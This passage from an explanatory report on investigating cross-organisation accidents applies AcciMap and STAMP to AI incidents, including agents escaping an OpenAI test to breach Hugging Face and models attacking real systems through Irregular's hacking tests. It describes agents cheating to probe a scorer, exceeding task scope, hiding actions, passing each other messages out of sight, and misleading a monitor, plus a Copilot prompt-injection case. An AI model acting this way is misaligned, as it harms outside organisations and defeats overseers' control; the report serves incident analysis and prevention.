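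A sceptic can object that nearly every organisation tries to save money, and most don't have disasters. Investigators who look for cost pressure after an accident will therefore always find some. The best reply is to check the records for the migration itself. If the theory is right, tests should have become shorter over the years, or reviews less frequent, in more than one organisation. If an organisation tested as much in the month of the accident as it had at the start, drift is a poor explanation of its part in the accident.

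Rasmussen proposes showing people where the limit is and letting them practise working near it. He doubts that wider margins will help for long, because people adapt to them, and he thinks safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps them up. At the software firm, a screen showing the percentage of dosage questions that arrive without a medicine list would show staff part of the limit. They would also need to know that the hospital had no other safeguard, which they could learn only from the hospital.

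Rasmussen also insists that researchers must study risk control separately for each type of hazard, because people need different information and actions to control each one. An investigator of AI products can therefore use his shipping case to decide what to ask, but it is not evidence about those products.

### What researchers found between companies

The growth of outsourcing has led safety researchers, including Jean-Christophe Le Coze, to debate whether it raises the risk of major accidents. Milch and Laumann's 2016 literature review collected the empirical studies on outsourcing in industries where a major accident is possible. Milch and colleagues described the work while it was under way. They searched Web of Science, PsycINFO and Google Scholar, checked the reference lists of relevant publications, and had found 15 articles by June 2014. They then grouped similar findings into themes,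 of which the published review has four.

Economic pressures include trade-offs between safety and production, and companies blaming one another when something goes wrong. This idea draws partly on research into the railways after British Rail was privatised. The pressure differs slightly from the one Rasmussen described because it comes through the contract. A supplier may know that a job needs another week, but also know that the customer can hire someone else.

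Milch and Laumann use "disorganisation" to cover confusion about who is responsible for what, poor communication, and safety procedures too cumbersome to follow. Each company brings its own management system, and two systems may both cover a task or both omit it. In the hospital case, the omitted task was testing the app with the finished model.

Dilution of competence means the people who do the work know less about it than the people they replaced. Contractors' employees may lack training in the industry, or be experienced but unfamiliar with the particular site. The hospital's programmers could be highly skilled and still not know why a chatbot needs a list of medicines.

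The remaining theme, organisational differences, includes different ways of doing the same work and distrust between employees of different companies. Milch and Laumann conclude that all these problems make it harder to see and control the whole operation. Hidden faults accumulate, and the safety work that should uncover them gets worse.

Their later study of offshore reports provides a partial check on the review. Problems with competence appeared in 17 of the 22 reports, communication breakdowns in 16, and unclear roles and weak quality control in 12 each. In one incident, an unsecured anchor damaged the hull of a mobile drilling unit, which then began to lean. Engineers had made separate calculations for the hull, the anchor winches and the supports that held the anchors, but nobody had assessed whether they were compatible. In another, a contractor did not supervise a subcontractor's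 work on a pressurised pipe as it normally would have, explaining that it had no expertise in the technique and that earlier jobs had gone well. Any buyer that hires a specialist for expertise it lacks faces the same difficulty, because it can't check the work.

Economic pressures and organisational differences did not reappear in the offshore reports. Milch and Laumann suggest that these problems may contribute less to Norwegian incidents, or that the investigators failed to uncover them. The second explanation seems more likely because the investigators relied mainly on interviews, and a contractor's employee has good reason not to tell a regulator that the customer wanted the work done quickly. The reports therefore don't support Rasmussen's theory, but they are only weak evidence against it.

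Milch and Laumann found similar problems between units of the largest operating company. A large company can apparently be as hard to coordinate as several small ones, so an investigator shouldn't assume a handoff is safe just because both sides have the same employer.

The wider research project also included plans for 40 to 50 interviews with employees of operators and contractors. Its later findings were more encouraging about people's ability to manage the complexity. Good working relations between employees of different companies appear to help them work safely, and middle managers are central to focusing everyone on the same goals.

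### When the link is a software service

Nearly all of this research concerns people who work at the same site or handle the same physical equipment. A contractor's employee on an oil platform can look at an unfamiliar winch and ask the operator's staff about it. The hospital's programmers and the software firm's trainers may never speak to each other, and neither group can see what the other is doing.

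The distance between organisations weakens high-reliability practices most, because they depend on people who train together and know whom to ask. These practices can still be useful inside each organisation. Companies also find it harder to build good relations when their usual contact is a support form, although they can arrange for named engineers to talk regularly.

Perrow's theory applies more strongly because a software firm can change a service for all its customers at once, and the changed answers reach users immediately. But software also makes the coupling easy to loosen. The firm can keep the old version available for a month, or release the new one to a single hospital first.

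The scattered warnings Turner described are in some ways easier to collect in an AI supply chain, because a service can record every message and answer. But someone still has to keep the records and be allowed to compare them, and a privacy rule like the hospital's may prevent this. The drift Rasmussen described is easy to overlook in software, because a company can save money by switching to a smaller model or dropping a test, and the product looks the same the next day. Milch and Laumann's theme of disorganisation applies almost unchanged. Their theme of dilution of competence takes a new form, because people's knowledge of a model can go out of date without their noticing, as happened to the hospital's doctors.

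| Theory | What an investigator should look for | When the link is a software service |
|---|---|---|
| Turner: incubation | Complaints and odd events that different organisations knew about before the accident, and the belief that made them seem harmless | Applies well. Compare support requests, message logs and users' complaints from both sides |
| Perrow: complexity and coupling | Effects that nobody planned, and points where nobody had time to step in | Applies strongly. Check how fast updates and answers spread, and whether anyone could delay them |
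| High-reliability research | Whether people reported small errors, knew whom to ask and could stop the work | Applies mainly inside each organisation, unless staff of both are in regular contact |
| Dulac and colleagues: unsafe interaction | Parts that met their specifications but were dangerous in combination | Applies strongly. Test the finished product with the messages it really receives |
| Rasmussen: migration | Savings over several years, and defences that each side expected the other to maintain | Applies, but needs dated records of tests, staffing and model versions |
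| Milch and Laumann: four themes | Pressure in the contract, unclear roles, missing knowledge, and different working habits or distrust | Unclear roles and missing knowledge apply directly. Contract pressure may appear only in the terms of service, and distrust matters less where staff never meet |

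## Collecting evidence and tracing causes with AcciMap and STAMP

The records of an accident in a supply chain are usually spread across several companies, some of which delete theirs within weeks. An investigator's first job is therefore to find out which companies hold which records and ask for them to be kept. Two methods from safety research, AcciMap and STAMP, then help to trace the causes.

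### Who holds the records

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as browsing the web or running code. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agents' accidents into three types and sets out which records can reveal which causes.

System factors come from how people built the agent and stay the same between uses. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that connects a model to its users and tools). Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague task, a broken tool or missing information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent responded to these conditions, such as overlooking or misinterpreting something, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one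 badly. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

The hospital chatbot is simpler than an agent, but its accident had all three types of cause. The training pairs always included a medicine list (system), the patient's message arrived without one (contextual), and the model gave a dose without enough information (cognitive). The software firm's records could show all three, but only the hospital's records could show why the list was missing, and only the data company's could show why every training question had one.

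| Record | Who holds it in the hospital case | Type of cause it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's message | The hospital as she typed it, the software firm as the model received it | Contextual |
| System prompt | The software firm | System |
| The model's answers, and its written reasoning if it produces any | The software firm, because it runs the model | All three |
| Network logs with times and request numbers | The hospital, the software firm and the cloud company | All three, mainly by linking other records |
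| Configuration and change records | The software firm for the model, the hospital for the app | System |
| Training pairs and the instructions for writing them | The software firm has the pairs, the data company the instructions | System |
| Contracts, and the emails exchanged while agreeing them | Both parties to each contract | Outside the three types |

The last row is an addition to Ezell and colleagues' scheme. They designed the scheme to explain an agent's behaviour, so they don't list contracts among the records to collect. Contracts and related emails are often the best evidence of what each organisation expected the other to do.

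Investigators may have little time to collect some of these records. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider stored nothing. If the hospital's doctors took six weeks to connect the patient's ulcer with the chatbot, a 30-day log would no longer contain her question. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when an investigation requires it, and keep logs longer where the agent's work is riskier. Longer storage also means more patients' messages could leak.

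Written reasoning can reveal all three types of cause, but Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. An investigator should therefore also try to repeat the event, using the same model version and settings. In the hospital case, somebody at the software firm could easily put the patient's question to the model 50 times with her medicine list and 50 times without it.

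Public information is rarely enough to establish why an AI system failed. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Using published sources, Ezell and colleagues could name a plausible factor of each type. They could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the commands hidden in the email from its user's requests, or had recognised the difference and followed them anyway. An engineer would need to know which of these happened before choosing a fix.

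### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test itself, so this incident is separate from the breaches in tests that one contractor built for four developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks written by outside researchers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Many agents looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through a weakness in an internal service, and by 13 July they had obtained credentials, some internal data and private code from Hugging Face. Nobody at either company intended the breach, so it was an accident, although it looked like an attack to Hugging Face.

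The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test. They decide it need not stop | |
| 5 to 7 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal service. Staff contain the damage and resume testing | |
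| 11 to 13 July | Nobody connects the agents with Hugging Face | Agents break into its systems |
| 16 July | | It announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion by an AI system, but doesn't know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as its customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected | It receives the query |
| 19 July | A third alert leads staff back to the test | |
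| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | It confirms that it has already replaced two of them, and that an OpenAI server name appears in its own evidence |

Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in contact on 17 July, but each had only part of the evidence needed to explain the intrusion. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an unknown intruder. OpenAI had the prompts, the agents' reasoning and the messages they had left for one another. Staff connected these records three days later by comparing the credentials. The discovery was partly luck, because the alert that prompted the search concerned other activity by the agents inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI says that activity played no part in the intrusion.

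Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, accepting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. However, the staff who investigated the June alert had already discovered that agents were using the internal service to leave each other messages, and according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know this in early July.

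Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. For this, investigators recovered records from an outside computing service the agents had used and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs.

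The companies' different records led to different explanations of what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first public account on 21 July. Outside reviewers who read the agents' reasoning and messages concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. If the reviewers are right, moving the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

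OpenAI's records also contain evidence of all three types of cause that Ezell and colleagues describe, none of which Hugging Face could have established from its own logs. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Impossible tasks are a contextual factor. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the main model for probing systems outside its task, which is a system factor. The agents' reasoning shows that some recognised the intrusion was outside their task and joined in anyway, which is a decision-making error.

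### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to investigate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

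OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the reviewers, then extended it to six days. The reviewers initially had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's run, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method can miss agents that helped make the intrusion possible without taking part in it. The reviewers pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI later provided a broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimate that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

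The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, to read the transcripts. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In about 7 per cent of transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

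OpenAI told the reviewers that a switch to a fresh copy of the internal service on 6 July had erased the messages on the earlier board, although its technical report describes preserving the old copy's storage. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the switch. An investigator should ask for a copy of a damaged system before anyone repairs it, and ask who may read that copy.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. The reviewers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Their conclusions about the agents are still fairly convincing, because the reviewers could check them against many original records.

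Their report contains much less about people. The two sides had agreed to leave out the agents' training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June and resumed testing on 7 July, and OpenAI gives few reasons for either decision.

### Drawing an AcciMap

After collecting the records, an investigator has to connect events inside a computer with decisions made months earlier in an office. AcciMap is a diagram for doing this. Jens Rasmussen, who described how organisations drift towards danger, developed it with the Swedish researcher Inge Svedung. The usual steps are as follows.

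1. Write the harm near the bottom of a large sheet.
2. Divide the sheet into levels. From the top, these are usually government, regulators and industry bodies, company management, the people who plan and supervise the work, the events themselves, and the equipment and surroundings.
3. Write each relevant decision, event or condition on a card, with the record that supports it. Place the card at the level of whoever made the decision, or where the event happened.
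4. Draw an arrow from one card to another if the second would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, without the first.
5. Starting from the harm, follow the arrows upwards and ask what made each decision seem reasonable. Where the evidence runs out, write down the question.
6. Look for cards with several arrows leading out of them, since changing one of these could interrupt several chains of causes.

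The standard levels suit one company under one set of regulators. A supply chain has several companies, none in charge of the others, so the investigator can give each company its own column and draw the handoffs as arrows across the columns. The cards for the hospital chatbot might look like this.

| Level | Hospital | Software firm | Data company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Data protection law makes the hospital answer for patient records | The same law treats the firm as acting on the hospital's instructions | No evidence yet |
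| Regulators and industry bodies | No evidence yet | No evidence yet | No evidence yet |
| Company management | The privacy office orders staff to strip out patient records | The firm promises 95 correct answers in 100 on an agreed test | The company agrees to supply 20,000 pairs |
| Planning and supervision | Programmers remove the medicine list. Doctors try only the original model | Staff train on the pairs and put a list in every test question | Every question begins with a list |
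| Events | The app sends the question alone | The model gives an ordinary dose without asking anything | |
| Equipment and surroundings | The patient takes warfarin and is at home | No pharmacist reads the answer first | |

One chain of arrows leads from the privacy office through the programmers to the incomplete message. Another leads from the data company through the training to a model whose replies no longer include questions. The chains meet only at the level of events, at the model's answer. Higher up, the hospital and the software firm each made a change that the other needed to know about, but no arrow connects the changes because nobody passed on the information.

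Conversations that never took place are easy to omit from an AcciMap because people naturally write cards for things that happened. The investigator should go through each pair of neighbouring columns and ask what one side needed to know from the other. Here, this adds a card between the hospital and the software firm reading "neither side described its change to the other".

An AcciMap of the July incident would need columns for OpenAI, Hugging Face, the maker of the internal software and the team that built ExploitGym. That team belongs on the map because Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and impossible tasks led agents to look for other routes. Most of the cards would be at the lower levels, with almost none at the upper ones, because OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and nobody has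 published comparable evidence about budgets, deadlines or regulators. The missing cards may only reflect what OpenAI chose to publish, so the number of cards at each level is not good evidence that the causes were mostly technical.

### Control loops in STAMP

Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. A control is anything that restricts what a person, company or machine does, such as a law, contract, test or line of code.

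The basic unit is a loop. A controller gives an instruction or sets a limit, which Leveson calls a control action. The controlled process responds, and information about the result returns to the controller as feedback. The controller chooses its next action using a process model, which is its belief about the current state of the process. Many accidents happen because this belief is wrong. A control structure is a diagram of all the loops, with instructions running down the page and feedback running up.

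In the hospital case, the software firm was one controller, and the process it controlled was the chatbot's replies to patients. The firm could release a model, withdraw it or refuse a message. It received feedback from test scores and message logs. Its process model included the false belief that every message contained a medicine list. The test scores didn't reveal the error because every test question had a list. The firm could have found it through the logs, but the staff who read them didn't tell the people who had trained the model.

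The firm might now decide to refuse any message without a list. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and this one could be unsafe in any of them.

- **The controller doesn't provide it.** The firm lets a message through without a list, and the model recommends a dose. This is the original accident.
- **The controller provides it where it causes harm.** A patient writes that she is vomiting blood, and the chatbot refuses her message instead of telling her to call an ambulance.
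- **It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The firm checks for the list after the answer has appeared on the patient's screen.
- **It lasts too long or stops too soon.** The firm switches off the check once the hospital has fixed its app, and the app's next update removes the list again.

Having several controllers creates further problems. Gaps appear when each controller leaves a task to another, as when the hospital and the software firm each assumed that the other was guarding against a missing list. Controllers may also conflict when they overlap by acting on the same process. If the software firm instructs the model to ask about other medicines, and the hospital's programmers instruct it to answer in one sentence without questions, the model receives both instructions, but each programmer would see only their own, which looks sensible.

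### CAST after an accident

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is the STAMP procedure for investigating an accident. The investigator first establishes the basic facts and the safety limits that the accident breached, then draws the control structure that existed at the time. For each controller, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did and why that seemed right. The investigator then looks for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change, and finishes with recommendations and a way to check that somebody has carried them out.

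In the July incident, a CAST investigator would look closely at 27 June, when the on-call staff could have stopped the test but didn't. Concluding that they should have stopped it wouldn't explain their decision, so the investigator would ask what they thought the agents could reach, whether they had seen similar alerts before, and what consequences they would have faced for stopping an expensive test by mistake.

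The response to the second alert suggests that, in the company's process model, the danger lay in a faulty piece of software. Staff took the compromised service offline, limited what agents could request from it and reported the flaw to its maker. But the agents still had impossible tasks and a tendency to look for ways around them, and within three days of the restart they had found another way out.

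The largest flaw was in the control loop between the two companies. OpenAI could stop the agents but had no feedback from Hugging Face's systems, while Hugging Face could see the damage and remove the intruder but couldn't stop the test or find out who was running it. The loop closed only when the companies compared credentials on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The outside reviewers did not test this claim because safeguards were outside their scope. Even if the claim is correct, the monitoring gives OpenAI better feedback about its own agents,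 but a company that finds a stranger's agent on its servers also needs to know whom to call.

### STPA before an accident

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, applies the same ideas before anything goes wrong. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. The analyst then draws the control structure and asks how each control action could be unsafe in each of the four ways. Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which are the combinations of causes that could produce each unsafe action.

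*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a hypothetical AI company whose agent helps with confidential research but may not be trustworthy. The main loss considered is a leak of the company's secrets. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends it as a supplement to developers' existing tests, capability thresholds and emergency procedures. Developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but Mylius found no description of a systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius also expects that language models could do more of the analysis, because each stage of STPA follows set questions.

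Two of the unsafe actions in the study resemble what happened at OpenAI the following summer. In one, the responsible team is slow to shut down the agent after it tries to send data out. In the other, the agent stores information in shared files so that the information survives a memory reset. An analyst who lists several unsafe actions for each of two dozen controls will probably include some that later happen, so the resemblance doesn't prove foresight. Still, a developer who had worked through such a list would have had to decide in advance when staff must stop a test.

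Mylius's trial was small, following one of 18 hazards and examining four unsafe actions closely. It shows that the procedure can work on such a system, but not how much a full analysis would catch. Mylius also drew the boundary narrowly, treating the AI company as the whole system and the internet as outside it. Every loss in the example fell on that company, whereas in July 2026 the greatest harm fell on another company. Mylius acknowledges that a full analysis might include other people's losses. An analysis of a supply chain would have to include them, and the analyst would need information from organisations that may have no contract with the developer.

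### Choosing a method

AcciMap usually takes less effort to start, because one person can draft a diagram from published reports and a few interviews. CAST takes longer because the investigator has to reconstruct what each controller knew and believed. STPA requires time from people who understand the system. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. According to the published account, they found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if discovered earlier. The effort seems to have been worthwhile for Google, but this is a single case from a company with many engineers and full access to its own systems.

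Two people who draw an AcciMap of the same accident may produce quite different diagrams, because the method has no fixed list of causes to check. The four questions in STPA make analysts more consistent, and the recorded link between each unsafe action and a hazard lets a second analyst follow the reasoning. But analysts still have to decide which controllers to include in the diagram and where the system ends. With either method, it helps to have two people work separately and then compare results, because their disagreements often point to weak evidence.

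Each method also makes different things easy to miss. AcciMap has a place for laws, markets and budgets, but an analyst can easily leave out a warning that nobody sent. STAMP makes missing feedback easier to see, because every control loop should include it. But an analyst who draws only commands and reports may overlook pressure to save money, because it isn't an instruction from anyone in particular. Neither method gives the probability of another accident.

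When an accident involves many companies and the records are incomplete, an investigator can begin with an AcciMap to find out whose evidence is missing. CAST is then worth the extra effort at the handoffs where separate chains of causes meet. If the hospital and the software firm want to relaunch the chatbot, they should use STPA while they can still change the design. They would need to do it together, because neither knows enough about the other's part.

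## A worked analysis of the 2026 test breaches at four AI developers

Irregular, an Israeli security company, builds simulated computer networks in which AI developers test how well their models can hack. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet from Irregular's tests and broke into real systems. Nobody at these companies intended the harm, and a better handoff between the developers and Irregular would probably have prevented it, so the breaches count as accidents between organisations.

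The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a made-up story and has to break into a target machine to find a piece of secret information called the flag. Developers run these tests before they release a model. They want to find the limits of its hacking ability, so they test it without the filters that block hacking requests in the public version.

### From the first breach to the latest statement

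The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its explanation. OpenAI (2026) described its case on 4 August. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), both by journalists, give the dates for Meta and Google. The last two entries come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and from Bloomberg.

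| Date in 2026 | What happened, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's system |
| From April | Three other Claude models enter the systems of three organisations |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three company systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face in a separate test |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search its own transcripts and stops all its cyber tests |
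| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the three organisations. It reaches two, and neither had noticed anything |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that OpenAI's models were also involved |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms its case. Irregular won't say whether other clients were affected |
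| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while preparing transcripts for METR, which is to review the breaches |
| By 10 September | Anthropic publishes the January incident and its new explanation |
| 18 to 19 September | News of Google's case appears. Irregular confirms that all four companies' breaches were one issue |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff have employee-level access to its systems |
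| Early November | Irregular's chief executive blames human error and time pressure |

Irregular built the tests for all four developers but heard about the problem from a customer. Anthropic had looked for breaches only because OpenAI had just announced the one at Hugging Face. Eight days after that announcement, OpenAI learned from Irregular that its own models had also broken into a real website in an unrelated test. As far as the published accounts show, nobody noticed any of these breaches while they were happening.

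The four developers' involvement became public over seven weeks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company waited for its customers' statements before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes. The delay may have done little harm to the organisations attacked, because Irregular says it made sure they were told. But it hid the extent of the problem, because Google was not publicly named until September.

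Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about possible legal action or contact with the police. They may have stayed silent because they feared a lawsuit.

### The control structure

The diagram shows the control structure for Anthropic's tests, which are the best documented.

```
ANTHROPIC  <--- agreement on the set-up --->  IRREGULAR
  |     ^                                       |     ^
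  |     |                                       |     |
prompt  transcripts               scenario and        network
  |     |                     network settings        logs
  v     |                                       v     |
MODEL BEING TESTED  ------ actions ----->  SIMULATED NETWORK
                    <----- replies ------       |

|

open connection

|

v

REAL ORGANISATIONS
```

The real organisations gave Anthropic and Irregular no feedback, so the two companies could learn of a breach only by reading their own records. The other weak point is at the top, where Anthropic controlled what the model was told about the internet and Irregular controlled whether it was true. They could have discovered the mismatch when they agreed on the set-up, but the terms of that agreement are not public.

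| Party | What it controlled | What it believed | What feedback it lacked | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model, the prompt and the software that ran the model | The network had no internet access | A check of the connection before the tests, and live monitoring | It told the model that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search |
| Irregular | The scenarios and the network settings | The network was closed, and the fictional company's name belonged to nobody | Monitoring that could tell a real attack from a simulated one | It left the connection open and used a name that matched a real domain |
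| OpenAI, Meta and Google | Their models and their choice of evaluator | OpenAI expected an isolated test. Less is known about the others | A warning from Irregular before late July | Not established |
| The Claude models | Their own next action | The systems were simulated, or were real but part of the exercise | A statement of scope and, in at least two runs, a working way to give up | They attacked systems outside the exercise |
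| The organisations attacked | Their own defences | Not known | An alarm, in at least two cases | They left easy ways in, such as weak passwords |

### How the conditions combined

On an AcciMap, the card for the open connection would have the most arrows leading out of it, because every breach depended on it. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened on an isolated network. Either company could have found the mistake by checking every route to the internet before the tests began. Another company controlled the configuration of the environment for these tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that Anthropic had relied largely on that one layer of defence.

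The prompt's false claim that there was no internet access gave the model a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise. The claim would have been harmless if the network had been closed. Anthropic accepts that telling the model about the connection might have changed its behaviour.

The two companies describe the rest of the instructions differently. Irregular writes that the model received the target's name and the internal addresses where it could find the target. Anthropic writes that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because a prompt can give a model the target's addresses without restricting it to them.

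Anthropic later tested how much a stated limit would have helped. It replayed parts of the run by Claude Mythos 5, one of the four models, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three turns after reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These replays began when the model was already close to a harmful action. A limit in the original prompt might have kept it from getting that far, or might have lost its effect over a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

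The matching name explains only some of the breaches. Irregular usually checks that its fictional companies don't share a name with a real company or website, but this time it missed a little-known domain. Models that couldn't find the flag in the simulation looked for the company elsewhere and found the real one. This accounts for the case that OpenAI described and for four of Anthropic's seven runs. Those four runs all attacked the same company, while the other three reached other organisations in other ways.

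In two of those three runs, the intended target had disappeared. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, but Anthropic's seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If Irregular set the shutdown and Anthropic set the length of the run, as their division of work suggests, comparing the shutdown time with the run length would have revealed the problem.

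In the January run, Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times and began to look for other targets. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a working way to give up, that model always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. A working way to give up would therefore probably have prevented at least one breach, and providing one is much easier than making a model behave better.

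Irregular also mentions that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which can involve thousands of simulations. Dan Lahav, its chief executive, named time pressure as a cause in November. Time pressure could well explain why nobody read the logs closely enough, because almost everything in them looks like an attack and the breaches usually came after hundreds of turns. It explains the name less well, since Irregular's engineers chose it when they built the scenario. Irregular doesn't say who sets the deadlines. If its customers set them so that they can release their models on time, they helped create the pressure.

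### How rare the breaches were

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, contained breaches. The seventh run with a breach, from January, was not in the search because the AI agent Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a whole set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but this isn't a useful estimate of the risk, because the total includes training tasks, tests unrelated to hacking and logs of minor sub-tasks.

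The second search found all the incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is encouraging, but an AI reviewer can be misled. When Anthropic tried one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. This is a common-cause failure, since one false belief can undermine both the model's caution and the monitor meant to catch its mistakes.

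Irregular puts the breach rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but gives neither the number of simulations nor the number of breaches. A rate this low offers limited reassurance to a company that runs many tests. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the simulations were independent, the chance of at least one breach in 10,000 simulations would be 63 per cent. The simulations were not fully independent, because several breaches resulted from the same matching name.

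The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the connection was open, but nobody has published it. If only a small proportion of Irregular's simulations had the fault, the risk in those was much higher than 1 in 10,000.

### One issue or several

Irregular writes that its customers' later disclosures concern the issue Anthropic announced on 30 July, and traces that issue to "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and added in September that the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. The two accounts conflict if both companies mean the same thing by "scenario".

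Irregular may mean that the breaches at its other customers came from the scenario with the matching name. Its account focuses on that scenario, and its spokesperson told Martin that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". An environment issue fits Anthropic's evidence better than a fault in one scenario does. In the January run, the model found the same route to the internet that the internal research model later used in a different challenge, so the fault was probably in the environment the scenarios shared.

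One of Irregular's first steps was to disable the affected evaluation. That alone would have left the internet connection open for the other scenarios, but Irregular says it has also fixed the problems with internet access.

OpenAI calls the central mistake a misconfiguration, meaning that somebody set a control incorrectly. Anthropic also calls it that, but blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular as well. Lahav said that a misunderstanding arose because an error had left the isolation controls in the wrong state.

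If Irregular set a control incorrectly, better checks inside the company could prevent a repeat. But if the two companies had different ideas about which tests needed internet access, Irregular's engineers could have followed their instructions and still built an unsafe test. Irregular now plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which suggests at least some misunderstanding. The original instructions and emails would show which happened. According to Bloomberg, Lahav had disclosed few technical details by November.

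Lahav also said that Irregular solved the problem on the same day. He presumably meant the day the company learned of it, because the first known breach had happened about six months earlier.

### A faulty test or a faulty model

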